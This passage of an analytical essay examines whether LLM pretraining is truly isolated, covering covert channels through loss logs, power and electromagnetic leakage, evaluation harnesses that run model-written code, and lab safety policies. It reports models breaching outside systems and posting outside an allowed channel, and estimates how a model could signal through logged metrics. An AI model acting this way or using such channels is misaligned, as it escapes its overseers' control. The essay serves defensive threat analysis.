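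The usual reply is that a model that became aware during training would have almost no time to act. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* concedes that a model at this level would find it very difficult to attempt a takeover before the next training step changes its weights. If its goals also varied from one prompt to another, it would have to act within one context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The scenario even assumes that the model can't work out a side channel in that time, because that seems substantially superhuman.

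A pretraining step gives a model little room to reason. At the speed of the DeepSeek-V3 run, an entire K2 batch would take roughly 11 seconds, and the network scores each whole sequence in a single pass. In that pass, it can do only as many operations one after another as its layers allow, however long the document is. During sampling, a model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, so it can reason for as long as it keeps writing. The LessWrong commenter who raised the sandbox border doubted that current architectures, with hundreds of layers at most, could carry out a dangerous plan in one pass.

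The context window is probably a more serious limit than the next update. One step changes the weights only slightly, so a tendency the model has at one step will usually still be there at the next. But whatever the network computed about the current document disappears after each pass.

The same commenter noted that a whole plan doesn't have to fit into one pass. The model only has to work out its next action, and in a sandbox the best next action for almost any plan probably looks like ordinary text prediction. This partly answers the objection about time, but it also means the model is harmless while it is only scoring text. It could act differently once somebody loads a checkpoint and samples from it, because that copy can read its own output and its weights no longer change. The K2 Team kept around 90 checkpoints for evaluation over its largest run. The argument about awareness is therefore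 a better reason to be careful with evaluations than to fear the training step.

### Where the disagreement lies

None of these writers disputes the equations of the training step. Four questions divide them from the defenders of isolation:

1. How much of a computation's content gets out through logs, power use and the hardware itself?
2. What can a checkpoint do during an evaluation, when people read its text and machines run its code?
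3. If an opening exists, would next-token prediction teach a model to use it?
4. Do current runs still use a corpus that developers fixed in advance, and what can the weights carry with them when they leave?

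## Logs, power use and hardware effects

A training run sends metrics to its engineers and draws electricity from the grid, even if nobody samples from the model. The metrics and the power draw both depend to some extent on what the network computes.

### What engineers log, and what they do about it

Most teams log the training loss, the size of the gradient (its norm) and the throughput (tokens processed per second). These numbers have affected decisions for as long as large runs have existed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures unrelated to the model's predictions led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones.

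But the loss also diverged at times, meaning it rose and did not recover. The team then lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose the checkpoint by looking at the size of the final layer's activations and at a scaling factor that the software adjusts to keep small numbers from rounding to zero. They also tried a different optimizer partway through the run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

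Google's engineers went further with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year. According to *COPUS* (2026), they saw roughly 20 loss spikes. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike, so the model's errors determined which text it never trained on. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes an automatic version, in which a program detects a spike, skips the update and puts the data back into later batches at random. In that run, the order of the corpus depended on the model's outputs, so the premise that inputs don't depend on outputs was not strictly true.

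Engineers made several such interventions in a more recent run. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) puts the start of persistent loss spikes in this 32-billion-parameter model at around step 70,000. According to the retrospective by Marin, the open lab that trained the model, engineers had already noticed that large gradients usually came just before a spike, so at about step 56,400 they cut the maximum gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 they added a filter that shrank unusually large weight updates, and they also tried skipping such updates altogether.

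None of this stopped the spikes. At step 80,000 the engineers rebuilt the optimizer's state and then tried a different optimizer, but neither worked. Finally, they kept the existing weights but changed the architecture, adding a step called QK-Norm that keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism at a steady size. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared.

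Later in the run, the training loss shifted near step 190,000 although nobody had changed the data mixture. The engineers suspected that their shuffling method was producing batches of related text. They had also found test questions from a mathematics benchmark in the training data. They restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and different mathematics data.

Marin's loss curves were public during the run, and people outside the lab wrote to the developers about the spikes. Some said the run was doomed, and others thought the curves looked acceptable. Loss is calculated from the model's predictions, so those predictions affected what people wrote before training had finished. The K2 Team has also released the logs of all its training stages.

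*K2-Horizon* gives the best count of such decisions. Pretraining of the largest model included 40 rollbacks to a checkpoint before the latest one, 35 of them after a loss spike. The longest rollback went back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. In the first phase, 69% of the spikes were on branches of the run that the team later discarded.

The effects can also outlast a run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that developers saw spikes in an earlier model and then removed repeated token sequences from the next model's corpus, because these can cause spikes.

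Engineers have therefore changed learning rates, data and even an architecture in response to logged numbers. In all these cases, they learned whether training was going well, but they could not tell from the loss curve which words the model had predicted. The stronger worry is that a model could use a log to convey information of its own.

### How much could a loss curve carry?

Suppose a model could raise its loss, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), on purpose. In a batch of 4 million tokens, adding 10 nats to the loss on each of 4,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the batch, would raise the mean loss by 0.01 nats.

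A ten-nat increase in loss on one token divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000, so a probability of 0.41 would fall to about 0.00002. The gradient on the correct token's logit would go from -0.59 to almost -1, its largest possible size, so each step that carried a signal would also train the model not to produce it.

The cost depends heavily on how many tokens the logged number averages over:

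| Logged average | Tokens | Extra nats for a rise of 0.01 | Tokens with 10 extra nats each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative batch | 4 million | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Batch of the largest K2 model | 33.6 million | 336,000 | 33,600 |
| A data source that makes up 0.5% of that batch | 168,000 | 1,680 | 168 |
| One sequence in that batch | 8,192 | 82 | 8 |

A reader of the log would also have to tell the signal from ordinary noise. *K2-Horizon* describes a brief spike from 0.89 to 1.07 as about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which puts that fluctuation at roughly 0.012. A rise of 0.01 in a single step would therefore be invisible, but a long series of steps could still carry a message. If the noise is roughly normal, Shannon's formula gives the maximum number of bits per step,

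$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $S$ is the variance of the signal and $N$ is the variance of the noise. A signal as strong as the noise could carry half a bit per step, at an average cost of about 400,000 nats. Over 450,000 steps, that comes to 225,000 bits, or about 28 kilobytes. The 60-character command from the earlier discussion of leaked weights would need 960 steps.

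The bandwidth is large enough for a short, harmful message, so limited bandwidth alone doesn't show that pretraining is isolated. Two other obstacles seem much more serious.

The first difficulty is coordination. The network processes the 4,096 sequences in a K2 batch essentially separately. Adding 10 nats to the loss on every token of one sequence would raise the batch's mean loss by only 0.0024, so the network would have to do this on about five sequences at once to match the usual fluctuation. It uses the same weights on every sequence, but it can't pass information between them about which bit to send. The input doesn't include a step number either, so the network has no direct way to track how much of a message it has already sent. It is easier to imagine a fixed habit, such as mispredicting every document about zebras. The loss would then be higher whenever more of these documents came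 up in the corpus, but the order of the documents would determine that pattern, not the model.

The second obstacle is that nobody at a laboratory is decoding the loss curve. An engineer who saw thousands of small, regular bumps would probably suspect the data loader. The K2 Team's loss monitor responds reliably, but it can only restart the run or send a notification. With a normal loss of 0.88, triggering a restart would take at least 38 million extra nats over ten steps, or 10 extra nats on each of about 1.1% of the tokens. The monitor checks once every 30 minutes, so it could pass on at most 48 yes-or-no signals a day.

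This estimate is rough, and some of its assumptions favour isolation. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so a model could add far more than 10 nats. Teams also log several numbers at once, and each might carry something extra. (There is a hard limit for any one of them: if a program stores the loss as a 32-bit number, 450,000 steps can't yield more than 1.8 megabytes.)

The biggest omission is detailed logging. If a program recorded the loss of every sequence, a single forward pass could control one of the logged numbers without coordinating with other passes. Nobody would notice a rise of 0.01, because documents vary greatly in difficulty, but the pass could easily produce a much larger rise. A program that recorded the most likely token at each position would come close to publishing text. A laboratory that wants to rely on isolation should therefore treat such records as model output,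 even though no one has sampled from the model.

### Power swings

Large runs also affect the electricity supply. The accelerators in a cluster compute, pause to exchange results, and then compute again, almost in lockstep. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of an NVIDIA H100 GPU falls by 80% almost instantly when it pauses. If 50,000 GPUs rated at 700 watts did this together, demand would fall by 28 megawatts.

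*Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) describes power swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds at the largest data centres. Grid operators can detect such effects from a distance. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies how slow power fluctuations from training can excite the grid's natural oscillations.

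So pretraining has physical effects well beyond the building. A physical effect counts as an outbound channel only if the content of the model's computation determines what it carries and a person or system outside responds to that content. The power swings almost completely fail the first condition, because the software's schedule sets their timing. The GPUs would pause at the same points whether the network predicted "Paris" or "Lyon". Someone who measured the swings could probably work out how long a training step takes, but not what the model predicted.

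Data centre operators also have their own reason to remove the power swings, which can damage equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that runs on the GPUs and uses power when training demand drops. On a region-scale training cluster, it completely removed the pulses caused by training. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads a sudden drop in demand over tens of seconds. Both methods would make it harder to infer anything from a data centre's total demand, though much smaller differences could remain after the large pulses are removed.

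### Power and timing depend partly on the data

During training, a GPU spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and the power this takes depends on the numbers in them. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that power on an NVIDIA A100 varied by up to 67% when the matrices stayed the same size but their values changed.

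The numbers being multiplied can also affect how long a computation takes. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) timed two kinds of matrix multiplication on a newer chip, the B300, changing only the values of the weights. One took 31.1 milliseconds with ordinary random weights and 18.9 milliseconds, or 39% less, with weights of zero. The other took 21% less time with zeros.

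A likely explanation is that circuits use energy when bits change between 0 and 1, and uniform data causes fewer changes. A chip near its power limit slows its clock, so data that uses more power can also take longer. But Tao and colleagues didn't record power or clock speed during this test, and they say the result comes from a single run and has no established mechanism. In earlier experiments they review, power differed by up to about 40% with no consistent difference in running time.

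These results are good evidence that a GPU's power use contains some information about a model's computation. They are weaker evidence of how much information gets out, because the largest differences come from comparing random numbers with zeros or constants, while a real network has varied weights at every step. In the test by Tao and colleagues, changing from one random distribution to another altered the times by only 2% and 4%. The effect of a different prediction for one token must be far smaller, and in a K2 batch it would be mixed with the effects of 33.6 million other positions.

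A mixture-of-experts network has somewhat more influence over timing. A component called the router assigns each token to particular experts, and an uneven assignment can give some GPUs more work than others, which can change how long a step takes. This effect is measurable, but engineers who saw it would interpret it as a load-balancing problem.

### The evolved radio

Training might discover a physical trick that no engineer had planned. The best-known precedent for optimization doing this is an experiment described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many candidates, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. The candidates were real electronic circuits made from ten transistors, connected through a board of programmable switches.

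The aim was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal at that frequency. A device measured each circuit's output over about 2 milliseconds, and the score was higher for a strong signal as well as for the right frequency. Layzell had to reward strong output even when it was only noise, because oscillation was so unlikely to appear by chance. Half of the 20 runs produced a successful oscillator.

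Some circuits that scored well didn't oscillate stably. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Nobody had designed the board for this, and a simulation that included only the physical effects the designers considered relevant could not have produced it. Another group of circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, and some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

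The experiment shows that optimization can exploit physics that its designers overlooked. This is a serious challenge to the argument that a system can't use a radio because nobody gave it one. But the evolutionary algorithm selected circuits according to a physical measurement, which pretraining doesn't do. If a radio signal improved a circuit's measured output, the circuit survived, and the algorithm needed no information about the cause.

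Gradient descent uses the network's equations to calculate how the loss would change with the weights. Those equations have no term for a chip's temperature, its power supply or a radio wave, so the gradient can't point towards weights that produce a useful physical effect. Such an effect might still occur by accident, but the training step would not reinforce it. Engineers do select on physical results when they choose between whole runs, for example by throughput, but they make far fewer choices than an evolutionary algorithm does.

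According to Bird and Layzell, selection can turn a device into a new kind of sensor only if the device is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts are sensitive to many influences. A GPU meets only the first condition well. Its digital circuits settle at one of two values, so small disturbances don't change the result. The evolved circuits had no such protection, and replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

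Pretrained weights depend much less on a particular machine. Meta's team replaced more than 100 hosts during the OPT run. Marin moved its model from one generation of Google's TPU chips to another at about step 21,000, and the Google Open Source Blog reports that performance stayed excellent. A trick that depended on one chip's quirks would probably not have survived either change.

The radio was also a receiver. Transmitting a signal would have helped a circuit only if something had received the signal and responded in a way that improved the circuit's score, and nothing in the experiment did.

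Gradient descent does exploit flaws in the loss it minimizes. Tao and colleagues describe a failure they call Token Gerrymandering, in which the router learns to lower the penalty for uneven use of experts while the actual imbalance grows. Their evidence is a worked example and one training run. This is probably the closest pretraining counterpart to the evolved radio, and it has physical consequences if some GPUs end up with more work. But the router learned to exploit the penalty because the penalty was part of the loss, and training did not reward it for the effect on the hardware.

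### Memory faults and electromagnetic leakage

There seems to be little public evidence about the two remaining hardware effects in pretraining. A bit stored in memory can flip because of a defect, radiation or electrical disturbance from nearby activity. In a training job, this usually causes a wrong number or a crash.

A memory fault could serve as an outbound channel only if the model's computation flipped a particular bit that another program used, and the change had a useful effect other than crashing that program. The K2 Team shared its cluster with other workloads, so other programs can be running nearby. But matrix multiplication reads memory in much the same order regardless of the values stored there. A router gives the model slightly more control, because the choice of experts affects which data the GPUs move, but the model still gets no feedback that would let it learn which choices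 cause a fault.

Electromagnetic leakage is more plausible. Changing currents give off some radiation, and since the power a chip draws depends partly on its data, the radiation presumably does too. Byrnes's example of a memory chip that emits radio signals when a system thinks about zebras therefore exaggerates a real effect. In a large run, though, thousands of chips process different documents at once, and their emissions overlap.

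Someone with a good enough antenna might still learn something about the computation from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. That would be a security problem for the laboratory, but as with a stolen checkpoint, the eavesdropper would be acting, not the model. To use the leak, the model would have to shape the emissions into a message that someone could understand, without ever having received a reply.

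## Evaluating checkpoints: generated text, executed code and human readers

Engineers run evaluations to get information out of the model, whereas a message hidden in a chip's emissions would reach nobody unless an eavesdropper looked for it. To evaluate a model, they load a saved copy of the weights, test it with questions and record the results, often while the training run that produced the copy is still going.

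Evaluating a checkpoint isn't pretraining, as a defender of isolation can point out. The copy runs in a separate job, and the training loop carries on without it, so the training step can still be called isolated. But this doesn't support the larger conclusion people usually draw, that an unfinished model can't affect anything until its training ends. Whether that is true depends on what the tests allow to reach the outside world, which varies a great deal.

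### From one number to a page of text

Of the ways to evaluate a checkpoint, measuring held-out loss releases the least information to the outside world. Engineers run the checkpoint with teacher forcing on documents that aren't in the training corpus and average the loss, which is the same computation as a training step without the update. Some teams instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.88 becomes a perplexity of about 2.41. Either way, the result is a single number, much like the ones in the training logs.

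A benchmark can also test a checkpoint on multiple-choice questions without having it write anything. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and offers Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille. The harness, which is the program that runs the benchmark, feeds the network the question followed by each answer and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the totals are -1.2 for Paris, -2.1 for Lyon, -3.5 for Nice and -4.0 for Lille, Paris has the highest total and the harness counts the question as correct. The harness compares only these four answers, although the network may have given some other word a higher probability. The checkpoint can only choose between texts that people wrote, which conveys at most 2 bits per question, and the percentage score on 1,000 such questions conveys at most about 10 bits.

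Other benchmarks require the model to generate its answer as text. For a mathematics problem, the harness samples tokens until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A marking program then searches the text for the final number and compares it with the stored answer. With the K2 vocabulary, a 500-token answer can carry up to about 9,000 bits. The score records one bit, whether the answer was correct, and the text usually stays in a results file.

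The program that marks the model's output could itself be compromised by that text. A ten-line script that looks for a number is hard to attack, but a complicated parser may have exploitable bugs. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for workloads that execute model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes.

Laboratories sometimes use another model to grade answers that have no single correct form. This grader reads the whole answer, and the text can influence it. For example, an answer that ends with a claim that it deserves full marks might get a better grade. The worst result is a wrong score if the grader can only return scores. But a checkpoint's answer could also affect how a grader with tools uses them, so a laboratory would need to check the grader's permissions as well as the checkpoint's.

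| Test | What the checkpoint produces | What leaves the test |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Probabilities for existing text | One average |
| Multiple choice, scored by probability | Probabilities for answers that people wrote | The share of correct answers |
| Free answers, marked by a program | New text | A score and usually a file of answers |
| Free answers, marked by a model | New text | A score from a system that has read the text |
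| Code, run against tests | A program | A pass rate, plus anything the program does while it runs |
| Samples for staff | New text | Whatever the readers remember, repeat or act on |

The top two tests hardly affect the argument for isolation, since no program executes the output and people see little of its content. The difficult cases are executed code, which acts immediately but only within the machine's permissions, and human readers, who react slowly but can do anything a member of staff can do.

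### A code benchmark, step by step

HumanEval is a set of short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021 along with a harness for running them. Each problem gives the start of a function, with its name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. A made-up example would be a function called `sum_even`, described as adding up the even numbers in a list. The test then goes like this:

1. The harness's user gives the checkpoint this beginning, and the checkpoint continues it one token at a time, as it would continue any other text.
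2. A script saves the continuation to a file.
3. The harness joins the beginning, the continuation and a set of unit tests into one program. For `sum_even`, the tests might check that the list 1, 2, 4 gives 6 and that an empty list gives 0.
4. The harness runs this program under a time limit.
5. It records whether the program passed, failed or timed out, and calculates a pass rate over all the problems.

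At the fourth step, a processor runs code that the model generated. This is the clearest exception to the premise that no program executes the model's output. The benchmark runs the code by design, because it can't measure anything otherwise.

One benchmark can involve a lot of execution. The example in OpenAI's *human-eval*, the repository that contains the harness, takes 200 samples for every task, which makes 32,800 programs in all, and the displayed run gets through them in about 16 minutes. The extra samples allow the harness to estimate pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples pass, the usual estimate is

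$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 correct programs out of 200, pass@1 is 0.05 and pass@10 is about 0.41. The harness runs all 200 programs to get these numbers, including the 190 wrong ones.

A low score therefore doesn't mean that little code was run. The harness has to run failing programs just as it runs working ones, even for a model that scores zero. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the problems with one sample each, while Codex, a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code, solved 28.8%. The comparison shows that more training on code, without any practice at using a computer, can turn a model that writes no working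 programs into one that writes many. Since current pretraining corpora include code, that change can now happen during pretraining.

### Warnings, switches and sandboxes

The people who write these harnesses know that they are running untrusted programs. OpenAI strongly encourages users of HumanEval to run it only inside a robust security sandbox. It ships the harness with the line that executes the generated code commented out, so users must uncomment it before any of that code will run. According to the warning beside that line, overtly malicious code is highly unlikely in response to this set of problems, but a model may still write something destructive because it lacks ability or alignment.

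A weak checkpoint fits the first half of that explanation well. If the model writes a function to delete temporary files and gets the path wrong, the harness may delete other files when it runs the code. This can happen without the model intending it or knowing its situation, and half-trained models make more such mistakes than finished ones.

Other software handles the same risk in different ways. The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation harness, says that HumanEval requires a sandbox for running code. Its example command turns the sandbox on with one option, and a separate block of settings specifies a small Python container with tools for executing shell commands and Python. By contrast, Guidance's *Example*, a tutorial for a library that controls model output, has a small Qwen coding model write HumanEval solutions and runs them on the user's machine. It warns at the top that the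 notebook does this "without any checks".

These switches require an engineer to enable execution once, but an automated pipeline can then run code from later checkpoints without anyone deciding again. A warning also doesn't isolate the code, and a container may still have network access unless someone removes it.

For their own experiments, Chen and colleagues went further and ran the generated programs under gVisor, software that emulates the host computer's resources so that a program can't reach the real ones directly. Firewall rules blocked incoming and outgoing network connections, except those needed to control the experiment. A program in a sandbox like this still runs and uses some electricity and processor time, so pretraining that includes such tests isn't literally isolated from the outside world. But little more than the test result should get out, and the practical risk depends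 almost entirely on the sandbox.

The task also limits what a checkpoint can do. In HumanEval, the model writes one program and never sees the result, so it can't look for a weakness in the sandbox by trial and error, though the program itself could try several things before the time limit. A test in which the model runs a command, reads the response and chooses the next one is much more dangerous, because it gives the model feedback that a training step doesn't.

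A pass rate would not show whether a program had tried to reach outside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocked a network connection and the program crashed, the harness would count this as an ordinary failure, the same as a wrong answer. To detect such attempts, a laboratory would have to record blocked actions separately.

### How often laboratories test an unfinished model

In one open run, the K2 Team kept about 90 checkpoints for evaluation, spaced about 168 billion tokens apart. If the team had run HumanEval on each checkpoint with one sample per problem, its machines would have executed about 15,000 model-written programs, or nearly 3 million with 200 samples per problem. These are illustrative estimates, not counts from the run.

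Developers run code written by base models, which are text predictors with no post-training, as they did in the code tasks that guided Olmo 3. The K2 Team also uses evaluation findings to guide its later data, so a checkpoint's answers can influence what the model learns from in the next stage.

Probability scores are probably more common early in a run. A checkpoint that can't yet solve any problem keeps getting a pass rate of zero, as the 12-billion-parameter GPT model would have, while the probability it gives to a correct answer can rise steadily from the start. Generating text and executing code become informative once a model has some ability. As a result, the checkpoints most able to use a test to affect the outside world are also the ones most often tested in ways that could allow it.

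Frontier laboratories disclose much less about individual checkpoints. After an OpenAI model attacked outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it had temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some research workloads must therefore have had that ability before. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. It did not say whether any of these workloads tested pretraining checkpoints, how many programs such tests executed or what their sandboxes allowed.

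### What staff read, and whether it matters

Laboratories publish benchmark scores but rarely report how many samples their staff read during training. The output of evaluation harnesses does show what is available to read. HumanEval's results file, for example, lists each completion and whether it passed. An engineer who wonders why a score has dropped can open the file and read some of the failures. The engineer would then probably decide whether the checkpoint is healthy, whether the prompt format works and whether the next stage needs different data.

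Nobody is likely to read all 32,800 completions, so it matters how people choose which ones to read. Suppose one completion in 10,000 is unusually persuasive. The file would contain about three, and an engineer who read 50 random rows would have a 0.5% chance of seeing one. But if a colleague had sorted the file to put the strangest outputs first, or had posted the best ones in a chat channel, many people might see all three. By picking out the most interesting outputs, people do a crude version of the search that a manipulative model would otherwise have to do itself.

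A short text can have effects once it has readers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted a new training technique on a public contest page during an internal evaluation, although its instructions restricted it to an internal channel. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already read it, and six successive record submissions cite it. One of those submissions, which built on the technique, came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest.

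That model was a capable agent trained by OpenAI to work for long periods, and its post mattered because the idea was good. The case is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary sample from a half-trained next-token predictor would affect its reader. It is better evidence that a few hundred tokens can have an influence, and that deleting them soon afterwards does not necessarily remove it.

Defenders of isolation have a stronger reply, which is that a base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a plea for help, it writes more of the plea. It has no plan that carries over from one prompt to another, so someone who reads 50 samples sees 50 unrelated continuations, each shaped mainly by the prompt that the laboratory chose. The worry that an evaluator could become the weak point in a sandbox depends on the model trying to persuade the evaluator of something.

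This reply is convincing for routine samples from present base models, but it has limits. Text can affect a reader without any plan behind it, and the reader's reaction would still be an effect of the model's computation. A model can also continue a text whose narrator has a plan, perhaps competently if the corpus contained enough similar text. Such a plan would normally end with the sample. For it to continue across samples, the model would need a consistent tendency in its weights, which raises the question of whether next-token training would produce one.

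The reply also assumes that evaluators leave the checkpoint unchanged, but tests for dangerous abilities often begin by modifying it. The post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that under the first version of that policy OpenAI would fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities before testing it. Microsoft's policy allows for fine-tuning, several copies of a model working together, and connections to whichever tools bring out the ability under test. Evaluators have good reason to do this, since testing an unassisted base model would underestimate what a thief could do with it. But a checkpoint prepared this way is no longer a plain text predictor, so the point about standing plans is much less reassuring.

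### How the incidents of 2026 differ

The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents, and the others OpenAI disclosed that year, involved models using tools in reinforcement learning, evaluation or internal use, and none arose from next-token training.

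They do bear on how far a laboratory can trust a sandbox around a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system even after the company had rebuilt its defences. A HumanEval run can use a much weaker sandbox than an agent evaluation, but a laboratory may well use the same infrastructure for both.

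### Where developers' rules begin

Most of the relevant rules set when a developer must test a model, but they start at different points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Microsoft's policy is the clearest on pretraining. It requires an initial assessment during pretraining, another when pretraining is complete and another before deployment, followed by a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities. Amazon promises evaluations "during training", which on an ordinary reading includes pretraining. Google DeepMind gives the end of a pretraining run as an example of what may trigger an evaluation, which would then take place just after pretraining. Meta starts with "a first checkpoint", which could come from any stage of training.

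Other policies have required tests after set increases in computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. A pretraining run that ended with four times the effective compute of the last tested model would have needed at least two tests, one of them partway through the run. Anthropic set the threshold at a factor of four, or six months of accumulated improvements, in a policy that it has since replaced. The second version of OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. It mainly covers models and agents that the company plans to deploy, but OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

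The passages on timing that METR quotes include few details about the test conditions. They show that Microsoft tests a model during pretraining, but not how many checkpoints it tests, whether the checkpoints generate text or only score it, or whether any code they generate runs on a machine with a network connection.

Public rules vary in the same way. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at trigger points that they may define by training compute or stage of development. These points can fall within pretraining. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. Neither reporting duty covers an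 untested checkpoint in the middle of pretraining.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets these legal requirements, mostly applies from deployment onward. Its process for assessing and reducing risk covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks from models that evade oversight, internal deployments in some cases. The framework says that assessment "may" take place during development, so it allows testing during pretraining but doesn't require it. Its security rules also cover unreleased models, whose weights OpenAI protects with encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring. In this document, OpenAI therefore commits itself more firmly to preventing theft than to checking what an unfinished model writes.

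OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary, reports that a second team member would look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, and that any of the senior leaders reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

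The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They don't require a safety case for a pretraining run either. Some of the supporting measures could still affect pretraining checkpoints. OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, to attack its own sandboxes so that it can find and close gaps. It also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do in evaluations. During an investigation, employees could ask to see samples from a misaligned model. This would help them check the company's conclusions, but it would also mean that more people read the model's output.

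In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it. His main addition is that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. For code benchmarks, that would mean investigating blocked connections, which a pass rate doesn't distinguish from ordinary failures.

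OpenAI's operational rules match the actual points of contact with the outside world more closely than its safety cases do, because the rules depend on what a workload does and not on the stage of training. The isolation requirement of August 2026 applies to any workload that executes model-written code, so by its wording it would cover a HumanEval test of a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. The monitoring requirement covers all reinforcement learning, and evaluations with tools, for models above a certain capability level. Its detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token. A pretraining step samples no tokens, so the detectors have nothing to examine until somebody tests the model.

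OpenAI's November statement is broader. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and says it has cut entire research clusters off from the internet. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and from there to the public. The statement doesn't single out pretraining, but a plain reading of "frontier model training" would include it. If OpenAI applies the rule that way, an evaluation job inside the cluster could still execute a checkpoint's code, but it would be much harder for that code to reach anything outside.

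A later proposal would use the pretraining objective to trigger safety checks. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It suggests perplexity as one measure of whether a model has reached a threshold. A laboratory could measure perplexity at any point in pretraining, without sampling text or setting up a sandbox. This average over the model's predictions would then help determine whether the run could continue.

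## Whether training would teach a model to use an opening

A checkpoint's output can reach people through an evaluation job or a detailed log, but the checkpoint won't necessarily exploit this opening. It is much more likely to do so if training has rewarded it for affecting the world. Defenders of isolation argue that next-token prediction never rewards this.

### What one update rewards

Byrnes gave the basic version of this argument in 2019. Each update only makes the network more likely to predict the token that actually came next, and what the prediction led to afterwards has no effect on the update. Byrnes calls this training pressure "backwards-facing", a term he takes from Stuart Armstrong. If a network learned a strategy for getting easier files by chance, Byrnes argued, later updates would be just as likely to discard it at random.

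In his example, a system "predicts" a plea for help because it expects a file of zeros in return. Suppose the plea covers 15 positions and adds 30 nats to the loss there. A sympathetic engineer then swaps in 8,192 zeros, which the network predicts almost perfectly. If the loss on ordinary text is 0.88 nats per token, the swap reduces the total loss by about 7,200 nats, or 240 times what the plea added.

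Gradient descent would still make the plea less likely, because the update at those 15 positions makes the stored text more likely instead. At the zeros, the update makes a zero more likely after other zeros. Neither update reinforces the plea for bringing about the zeros.

David Wheaton, who has argued that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default, makes a similar point about neighbouring tokens. Because of teacher forcing, the network's prediction at one position does not affect how the next is scored. Wheaton concludes that pretraining does not reward a network for predicting the current word less accurately in order to predict a future one more accurately.

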